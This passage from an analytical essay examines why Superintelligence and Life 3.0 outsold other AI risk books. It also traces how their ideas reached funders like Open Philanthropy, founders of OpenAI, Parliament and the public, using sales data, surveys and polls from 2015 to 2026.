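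The model also leaves out most of publishing, including reviews, advertising, shortages and differences in quality, and it assumes that everyone reads exactly one of the two books. It therefore can't give the probability that luck made *Superintelligence* a bestseller. It shows only that a huge gap in readership can arise without any difference between the books.

### The twelve books in one table

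The table compares the twelve books on five proposed causes. A publisher counts as large if it is one of the Big Five, in Britain or America. The second column shows whether the author already had a popular book for general readers. Christian had co-written *Algorithms to Live By* and Brockman had edited many essay collections, so both count. The table has no column for press coverage because most of the books from established publishers probably had some, and much of the remaining coverage followed from endorsements. A question mark means the answer is not established.

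| Book | Large publisher | Earlier popular book | Famous endorser | Published after AlphaGo | Fairly easy to read | Readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| *Smarter Than Us* | No | ? | ? | No | Yes | Unknown |
| *Superintelligence* | No | No | Yes | No | No | Mass |
| *Surviving AI* | No | ? | ? | No | Yes | Unknown |
| *The Technological Singularity* | No | ? | ? | No | Yes | Unknown |
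| *Life 3.0* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mass |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| *Possible Minds* | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| *Human Compatible* | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| *The Precipice* | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| *The Alignment Problem* | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Unknown |

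The two bestsellers could hardly be less alike. *Life 3.0* has a yes in every column, and *Superintelligence* has only one.

*Superintelligence* found a mass readership without a large publisher, an earlier popular book by its author, a launch after AlphaGo, or easy prose. This one success is enough to show that an AI risk book does not need any of those advantages. A famous endorser may still be necessary, because both bestsellers had one.

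A claim that one advantage is enough is harder to refute. Refuting it requires a book that had the advantage and sold poorly, and none of the other ten books has a known sales total. *The AI Does Not Hate You* comes closest, since Chivers thought its sales had been disappointing. If it sold fewer than 100,000 copies, as seems almost certain, then a large publisher, a launch after AlphaGo and readable prose are not enough together. Barrat's book is equally incomplete evidence that a famous endorser isn't enough.

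The apparent link between famous endorsers and sales could be due to chance. If only three of the twelve books had a famous endorser, and endorsements had no effect on sales, both bestsellers would still be among those three about one time in 22. If six books had one, both bestsellers would be among them nearly one time in four. Publishers routinely collect praise for book jackets, so some of the books with a question mark in that column may well have had a famous endorser. And with five causes to check, there is a fair chance that at least one will match the pattern of success by accident.

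### Too few books, and the wrong ones missing

Five yes-or-no causes can combine in 32 ways. Twelve books can cover at most twelve of those combinations, so at least twenty have no book. A clean comparison needs two books that differ in only one respect. Only three rows of the table are complete, and no two of them differ in just one column. *Our Final Invention* differs from *Superintelligence* in two columns and from *Life 3.0* in two others, and those two bestsellers differ from each other in four.

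None of the five explanations accounts for Bostrom outselling Barrat. In the table, the two differ only in publisher and readability, and Barrat had the advantage in both. Something outside the table must have helped Bostrom, perhaps his Oxford post, the headlines about nuclear weapons, the date of his American launch, or luck.

The causes also tend to occur together. One of the five books published before AlphaGo had a large publisher, compared with five of the seven published afterwards. If the later books sold better on average, nobody could tell from this table whether the publishers or the news explained the difference.

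Some entries are also matters of judgement. Russell is marked "no" for earlier popular books because his well-known earlier book is a textbook. If the textbook counted, his row would match Tegmark's in every column except the one with a question mark.

Whether a book gets the label "mass" depends partly on the time of year. *Life 3.0* probably sold little more than 3,000 copies in its second week on the Times list. In late December, when people buy presents, a book needs to sell more than 10,000 to make the list, according to Northeastern University. Tegmark's book would have missed the list with the same sales at Christmas.

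A more serious problem is that people write more about books that sell well. Journalists profiled Bostrom, and his university counted his sales to support a claim for funding. Nobody had the same reason to count Shanahan's. As a result, the endorsement column has entries for only three of the twelve books, two of them bestsellers.

Salganik and Watts point out that expected hits that flop are hard to document because few people write about them. They did find one in music, the first album by the singer Carly Hennessy. MCA Records spent $2.2 million making and marketing it, and it sold 378 copies in its first three months. An equally expensive failure among AI risk books would show more about the power of publishers than another success would, but its publisher would have good reason not to publicize it.

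### Luck among strong candidates

Chance probably decides which of several good books wins, but seldom lifts a book with no advantages. The music experiments mostly support this. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the best ones eventually recovered.

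van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such recoveries are normal. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose book A over book B if left to themselves, but that by accident 95% of the early readers chose A. If later readers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will pick A. Once they equal the early readers in number, A's overall share is down to 75%, so the next group feels less pressure to choose it, and B gradually takes over. An inferior book can keep its lead only if new readers choose it at least as often as earlier readers did.

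He reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that people moved back towards the better option in all six. He then ran a longer experiment, in which the better option won every time. Hashemi and colleagues applied his method to the original music data and found that popularity moved closer to quality in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second.

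Correction can be very slow, though. In the example of the two identical books, if one reader in ten ignores what others chose and tosses a coin, the shares will drift towards half each. But if A leads 8–2 after ten readers, it will still have about 61% on average after 250,000. Van de Rijt also limited his argument to cases where people can easily find the less popular options. He set aside unequal media attention and limited shelf space, which both affect books.

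Market-wide figures also suggest that luck matters little unless a book already has some advantages. Wang and colleagues report that publishers and authors brought out more than three million books in the United States in 2015. Only about 4,000 new titles sold more than 1,000 copies within a year, and about 500 became New York Times bestsellers. A book chosen at random therefore had almost no chance of becoming a bestseller, but roughly one in eight of those that sold more than 1,000 copies did. So it is not especially surprising that one of these twelve has a documented place on a general weekly list.

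*Superintelligence* also had advantages in its press, its author's position and his early readers. Its sales over six years look less like an accident than two weeks on a bestseller list would, because readers had more time to lose interest. Luck may have affected mainly the size of its success. If Musk had mentioned Barrat's book instead in his line about nuclear weapons, the headlines would have directed readers to it, although it was harder to buy that summer.

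Different countries could serve as rough substitutes for the parallel worlds of the music experiment. Luck would be a less likely explanation if *Superintelligence* outsold the other books in Germany, Japan and Brazil alike, and a more likely one if Barrat or Shanahan came out ahead in some of them. The test would be imperfect, because foreign publishers prefer books that have already succeeded at home and Musk's tweets reach every country. But the publishers should already have most of the figures, since they normally track sales by territory to calculate royalties.

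## How the ideas spread from the books

Sales of *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* don't measure how much the books helped spread the idea that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The idea might have spread just as far if both books had sold a tenth as many copies, or its spread might have depended on every reader they had.

### Many readers or the right readers

One account is broad persuasion, in which many people read a book, a good share of them accept its argument, and they repeat it to friends until public opinion shifts and politicians and companies respond. Every step has to happen, and sales figures make even a shift in opinion look unlikely. If Americans had bought all 250,000 copies of *Superintelligence* sold by the end of 2020, and each buyer had been convinced and had convinced three other people, that would have been a million people, or about 0.4% of American adults, a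 change too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

In the rival account, two-step flow, a book needs far fewer readers because its ideas first reach a few influential people, who pass them on to everyone else. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed this after studying how voters in an Ohio county decided how to vote in the 1940 presidential election. The influential people they identified were mostly ordinary neighbours who followed the news closely. For AI risk, the people who matter most may instead be those with money, laboratories or newspapers. Some of them don't have to persuade anyone, because a funder can pay researchers to study a problem whether or not the public has heard of it.

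If the two-step flow theory is right, high sales help mainly by raising the chance that a book reaches an influential person who will pass on its ideas. A book with a few thousand readers could then matter as much as a bestseller.

### The funder who expected the book to fail

The best-documented influential reader is Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped found. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from doubting work on AI risk to advocating it, partly because he saw how people received *Superintelligence*.

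Karnofsky described the steps in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard the argument in 2007, from people who pointed him to Yudkowsky and MIRI. He found it interesting, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He took this to mean that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state.

By 2012 he thought he had found one. An AI system might work as a tool, which gives people information and leaves them to act on it, rather than as an agent that pursues goals. A tool seemed much less likely to escape human control. But after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI, he began to suspect that most researchers had no particular objection and were either uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious.

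Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out. He thought it made nearly the same case MIRI had been making for years without much success, but more clearly and carefully, and he would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

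So Karnofsky changed his mind largely because of the reaction to the book, and its text had little effect. Neither account of how ideas spread quite covers this role of fame. When nobody has rebutted a famous book, there may be no good rebuttal, whereas an obscure book has most likely gone unrebutted because nobody has read it.

A lack of published objections can be stronger evidence for an argument if it appeared in a famous book. As a made-up example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that experts have a strong objection. If they do, the chance that one of them publishes it might be 80% after a famous book and 10% after an obscure one. If none appears after the famous book, the probability that a strong objection exists falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. After the obscure book, it falls only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%.

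This reasoning assumes that experts would answer a famous book they thought was wrong. Some may have had other priorities. Karnofsky also admitted he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind, and he had already been moving in this direction. In June 2014, just before *Superintelligence* was published in Britain, he wrote that his best guess was that useful work was going undone. After the book came out, a conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico and his own reading about machine learning pushed him further. The book may therefore have only hastened his decision by a year or two.

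According to the University of Oxford, Open Philanthropy committed about $114.8 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI between 2015 and 2020, or roughly $460 for every copy of *Superintelligence* sold.

In its bid for research funding, Oxford told the assessors that Open Philanthropy's chief, Karnofsky, had named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he became convinced. That is close to what he wrote, but it leaves out that he had already looked through the book and expected it to flop. Oxford also said, correctly, that Open Philanthropy recommended the book to readers. The recommendation appears in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview on the website of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. The overview calls the book the most detailed argument for one particular risk, and adds that its own writers don't endorse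 every argument in the book.

### Musk, Altman and OpenAI

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and gave $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute in early 2015, which the institute passed on to researchers. MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year then, according to GiveWell, so the gift was enough to cover both budgets for about five years. But Musk already owned a stake in an AI company when he recommended the book, and nothing he wrote that August shows whether he was already worried about AI before Bostrom made the argument.

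The gift also shows that Tegmark's influence depended little on readers, because his institute was distributing millions of dollars for AI safety research two years before *Life 3.0* went on sale.

In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, then the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a parenthetical aside, he described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "the best thing I've seen on this topic". His reasons for concern included having learned, as a student in Stanford's AI lab, that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

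That December, co-chairs Altman and Musk announced OpenAI. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a few and that they wanted the technology to be widespread. Altman talked about making humans better and empowering individuals. The main lesson of *Superintelligence* is different, and Bostrom worries in the book that rival projects racing one another will cut corners on safety. In the quotations, the founders explain their plan for openness but don't mention the book.

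The founders of OpenAI certainly had Bostrom's ideas in mind the year they started the organization, and those ideas probably made some difference, though no one knows how much. Two-step flow can carry an idea to powerful people, but the author can't control what they do with it. In this case, the result may have been the opposite of what a cautious reader of the book would want, since OpenAI became one of the strongest competitors in the race to build advanced AI.

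Other readers shared the book's ideas in smaller ways. The British investor Ian Hogarth finished it on a flight to America and posted *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* because he thought a few friends might be interested. He observed that Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", seemed a bad one for work on something so powerful. In 2023 the British government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce. He had probably read much more about AI by then, so the notes show only that one future official came across the argument through Bostrom's book.

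Khatchadourian reported in 2015 that Bostrom had the status of a sage among Silicon Valley's elite and travelled nearly every month to give talks, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. But accounts of the influence of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are lopsided, because people who read it and were unmoved seldom wrote blog posts about it.

### Oxford's claims about policy

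Bostrom's supporters have compared *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, which helped bring about an American ban on most uses of DDT in 1972. Nobody has traced a comparable law to any of the twelve AI risk books.

The University of Oxford made smaller claims. It credited researchers at Bostrom's institute with influencing three groups in the British Parliament:

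- A House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI, after hearing from Bostrom's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt in March 2016.
- A House of Lords committee heard from Bostrom in October 2017. It went on to recommend more money for doctoral places in AI, and said that applicants for research grants should show they understood how others might misuse their work.
- An all-party group quoted another colleague, Allan Dafoe, and recommended more attention to what other countries were doing.

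Expert advice plausibly had some effect in these three cases, but they all depend on what the researchers told Parliament, not on anyone having read *Superintelligence*. The book's success may have helped get Bostrom invited. Still, paying for more people to study AI isn't an obvious response to a warning about extinction, and many other witnesses must have wanted it too.

Oxford's evidence that the book changed public thinking is much weaker. Oxford says that dozens of people publicly reported changing their minds, and quotes a reader who wanted to switch fields and work on controlling AI. A few dozen people would be a very small share of 250,000 buyers, though most people who change their minds don't announce it online.

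### What brought people into the field

Surveys of people who work on AI risk, or belong to communities that worry about it, are less selective than anecdotes about famous readers.

Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people in late 2020, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, for example by reducing existential risk. Rose, who ran the survey, asked them how much each of 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups had helped them do good. Organizations received 60–70% of the credit, and written works, including books and blog posts, received 20–30%. On another measure, which also counted conversations with particular people, individuals received about 30% and written works about 15%.

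The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer were among the few items that did well on every measure, and they did better than some whole organizations. Rose scored each author's works together, so nobody can tell how much of Bostrom's score is due to *Superintelligence*.

The same people also described how they first came across these ideas. According to Open Philanthropy, a friend or another personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). Classes at school or university accounted for about 4%, and Bostrom's work for less than that, at most about eight people. The median year of first contact was 2015, late enough for many of them to have found the ideas through *Superintelligence*.

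Bostrom's works therefore seem to have introduced few of these people to the subject but influenced many of them later. This is consistent with people reading a difficult book after someone they trust has told them the subject matters.

The survey is biased because it mainly covers people who stayed in the field. Anyone who read *Superintelligence* and decided the whole field was silly wouldn't have received an invitation. Respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names alongside their answers.

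A larger survey, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, found a similar pattern across effective altruism as a whole. Among the 1,912 people who reported where they had first heard of the movement, the most common source was personal contacts (16%), followed by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours (13%). Books, articles and blog posts together accounted for 9%. Many members of the movement care mainly about poverty or animals, so AI risk books can account for only part of that 9%. Podcasts were growing quickly as a source. They accounted for 15% of those who joined in 2020, and most of these people credited the podcast hosted by the writer Sam Harris.

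AI researchers outside these communities seem to have absorbed much less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, concludes that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. It also describes about a hundred interviews with AI experts in 2022, in which the researcher Vael Gates found that they preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material. If so, a bestseller by a philosopher was a poor way to reach the people who build AI systems, even if it worked well on the people who fund them.

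### Public worry from 2015 to 2026

If the books persuaded the public broadly, concern should have risen as people read them. The best test is a poll question repeated in the same words years apart. Monmouth University, in New Jersey, asked one in April 2015, nine months after *Superintelligence* first came out, and again in January 2023.

| What Americans told Monmouth | April 2015 | January 2023 |
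|---|---|---|
| Had heard of artificial intelligence | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |

Worry that AI could threaten human existence rose by eleven points, more than chance would usually produce with samples of 1,005 and 805 people. Opinion about AI's overall effects barely moved, according to Monmouth University (2023). That opinion was already gloomy in 1987, decades before any of these books, when 39% of Americans told another pollster that AI would do more harm than good.

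The books can't have caused much of the rise directly. Eleven points equals nearly 30 million American adults, more than a hundred times the number of copies of *Superintelligence* sold worldwide.

The pattern of worry also doesn't suggest that readers spread it. In 2015, 44% of Americans were worried about AI but only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in it, so at least 32% were worried despite having heard little or nothing. In 2023, people who followed AI news closely were about as worried as those who didn't. Adults under 35 had heard the most about AI and were the least worried, at 46%, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Films may have done more than any author to introduce older people to the idea, although Monmouth didn't ask about films.

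ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI released it two months before the 2023 poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. But AlphaGo's victory and nine of the twelve books also came between the two polls. A poll in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, would separate any effect of ChatGPT from those of the earlier events much better.

Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes two surveys of representative samples of American adults by two Stony Brook researchers. The first was in 2021, after all twelve books had come out, and the second was in 2023. Between the two, people became more confident in what AI could do and more opposed to giving it human rights. Because this change came after the last of the books, it favours ChatGPT as an explanation, though confidence in AI's abilities isn't the same as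 fear of extinction.

Comparing polls with different wording can be misleading. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The nine-point gap from Monmouth's 55%, recorded less than three months earlier, is more likely due to YouGov's harsher wording and differences in how the two pollsters reached people than to a drop in worry. AI was in the news almost constantly during those months.

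People can also say yes to a pollster without having had the danger in mind. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in the same month and found that they rarely picked AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival. Otto later reported that 24% of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI and that the share was rising. That is less than half the share who had told Monmouth they were worried, perhaps because asking people about a danger brings it to mind.

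A 2026 survey shows more directly how people react to the argument. On 11 March, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

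People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This gives some support to broad persuasion, since an hour of argument shifted newcomers quite a lot, but few newcomers attended. Nearly half of the 89 had already heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts, and even before the talk the group's average estimate was three times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Books about AI risk probably have the same problem, because the people whose minds would change most are the least likely to buy one. It is also unclear whether the effect lasted. Soares had an interest in the result, and some of the audience may have wanted to please him, although they answered anonymously.

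### Writing with fewer readers

If a few important readers matter more than many ordinary ones, some little-read writing should have had a large influence. The clearest examples of such writing are not trade books.

An academic paper by Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk might do more good than anything else. Acquaintances pointed Karnofsky to this argument after 2007, years before *Superintelligence* was published. Oxford later quoted an Open Philanthropy official as saying that it had been an important factor in the organization's early thinking, and Karnofsky's account confirms that he came across it early.

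Yudkowsky's works ranked with Bostrom's in Rose's survey, although he had published no trade book about AI risk before 2025. His influence came from blog posts and a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, all free online.

The ten books without a documented mass readership have had less visible influence. Ord's *The Precipice* received the most political attention, when a British prime minister quoted it at the United Nations. Most bestselling authors are never quoted this way, though the quotation doesn't show that the book changed policy. Armstrong influenced specialists through a 2016 paper with a DeepMind researcher on how to interrupt an AI system safely. His co-author called the paper one of the first steps in AI safety research. There is no comparable tribute to Armstrong's book, *Smarter Than Us*.

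Russell influenced Open Philanthropy's thinking in 2014, five years before he published *Human Compatible*. He agreed that Bostrom had identified a real problem, and Karnofsky noticed because Russell was a leading AI researcher. By the time the book came out, most of the people who might have acted on Russell's opinion already knew it.

Barrat, Armstrong, Chace and Shanahan had all published by the end of 2015, early enough for Open Philanthropy's survey to detect their influence, but none of them is among the strongest influences that Rose listed. The survey is a much poorer test for Russell, Ord and Christian, because Rose thought most of the influences it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018. Given Gates's finding about what AI experts like to read, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* could have done better than *Superintelligence* in machine learning departments. A survey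 of recent AI doctoral students would show whether they did.

The influence of *Superintelligence* on later authors is easier to see. Chivers reviewed it before writing his own book. Oxford also found a writer, Jude Mace, who traced her interest in the theme of *The Seed of the Violet Tree* to reading Bostrom.

### Tim Urban's version

The ideas in *Superintelligence* also spread through people who explained them more simply. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a long two-part essay about AI on his site, Wait But Why. It was free, chatty and much easier to read than the book.

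GiveWell, a funder that was about to spend millions of dollars on AI risk, saw Urban's blog posts as a summary of *Superintelligence* for lay readers. It recommended them to anyone who wanted something shorter and more accessible.

The essay introduced people to these ideas. Some respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey said they first encountered them through Wait But Why, either in this essay or in a later one about careers. About half as many credited the blog as credited Giving What We Can, which exists to recruit people to effective altruism. The staff member who analysed the answers thought this was surprisingly good for a blog.

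Urban's essay competed with *Superintelligence* for readers, but it also spread the book's ideas. Urban drew on both Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and would have written a different essay without *Superintelligence*. The survey therefore understates the book's influence, because it counts someone who learned Bostrom's argument from Urban as a reader of Wait But Why. Many of Urban's readers would never have finished *Superintelligence*. This is close to two-step flow in Lazarsfeld's original sense, with Urban as the well-informed neighbour.

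Free essays reached many people who wouldn't have bought the book, because anyone could read them without paying $30 or waiting for a reprint. But the book gave the argument its standing. Musk, Gates and the reviewers at national newspapers were responding to a book, and they would probably have given less attention to an Oxford professor's blog post.

### Complaints about how the argument travelled

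Many AI researchers disliked the way these ideas reached the public. Khatchadourian found that many prominent ones thought Bostrom's views were implausible, or a distraction from the benefits and moral problems of existing technology. At the time, AI could barely guide a robot through a door. One researcher said he worried about the danger no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a technology critic who worked at Microsoft, refused to call the disagreement a debate. He told Khatchadourian, "This is not an honest conversation," because he thought the people who feared AI were really turning to a kind of religion.

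Part of this criticism concerns celebrities. Musk's tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons did more for the book's fame than any of Bostrom's careful distinctions, but it left out the reasoning. Oxford seems to have found the comparison awkward too. Its funding submission quoted the tweet but cut it off just before the words about nuclear weapons.

Khatchadourian thought both sides had suffered because the argument took place on blogs and in newspapers rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and because headlines predicted either doom or a reprieve from it. Bostrom (2015) had made a similar complaint in *A Difficult Topic*, writing that people formed opinions on the subject too quickly, reduced new ideas to familiar clichés, and for some reason felt obliged to discuss science fiction.

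Some critics also attacked a caricature of Bostrom's argument. Open Philanthropy's staff went through an online discussion of *Superintelligence* among scientists and other thinkers, and agreed with Russell that many objections missed the strongest arguments. For example, critics pointed out that a machine wouldn't feel anger or ambition, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require it to.

A more troubling criticism is that the influential people were partly copying one another. Karnofsky took praise from public figures, most visibly Musk, as a sign that he had misjudged the subject. Tegmark's institute organized the Puerto Rico conference, which settled Karnofsky's doubts, and also received Musk's $10 million. Signs that seemed independent therefore came partly from one small circle of people who had read the same book. This resembles the music experiment, in which early downloads attracted later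 ones, but here the people who followed the earlier choices were also awarding grants.

Karnofsky had other evidence. He had talked to researchers himself, and had learned that the most exciting methods of the time seemed better suited to building agents than tools, which undermined his old objection. But his account still gives some support to the view that the field grew on prestige rather than argument.

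The charge that fear of extinction distracts from present harms is easier to check, at least for the public. If it were true, concern about those harms should fall as fear of extinction rises, but Monmouth's figures show no such fall. Concern about jobs held steady between the two polls, and the share who expected thinking machines to hurt people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%.

The critics could still be right about research money and newspaper space, which are more limited than worry. A foundation that pays for a study of superintelligence can't spend the same dollar on biased software. In its 2015 overview, Open Philanthropy did at least discuss surveillance, cyberattacks and military uses of AI, and judged that such risks might be as important as losing control of AI. One of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, told the organization that AI's effect on the balance of power between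 countries might be among the most serious and least studied dangers. He now runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose AI systems governments are arguing over.
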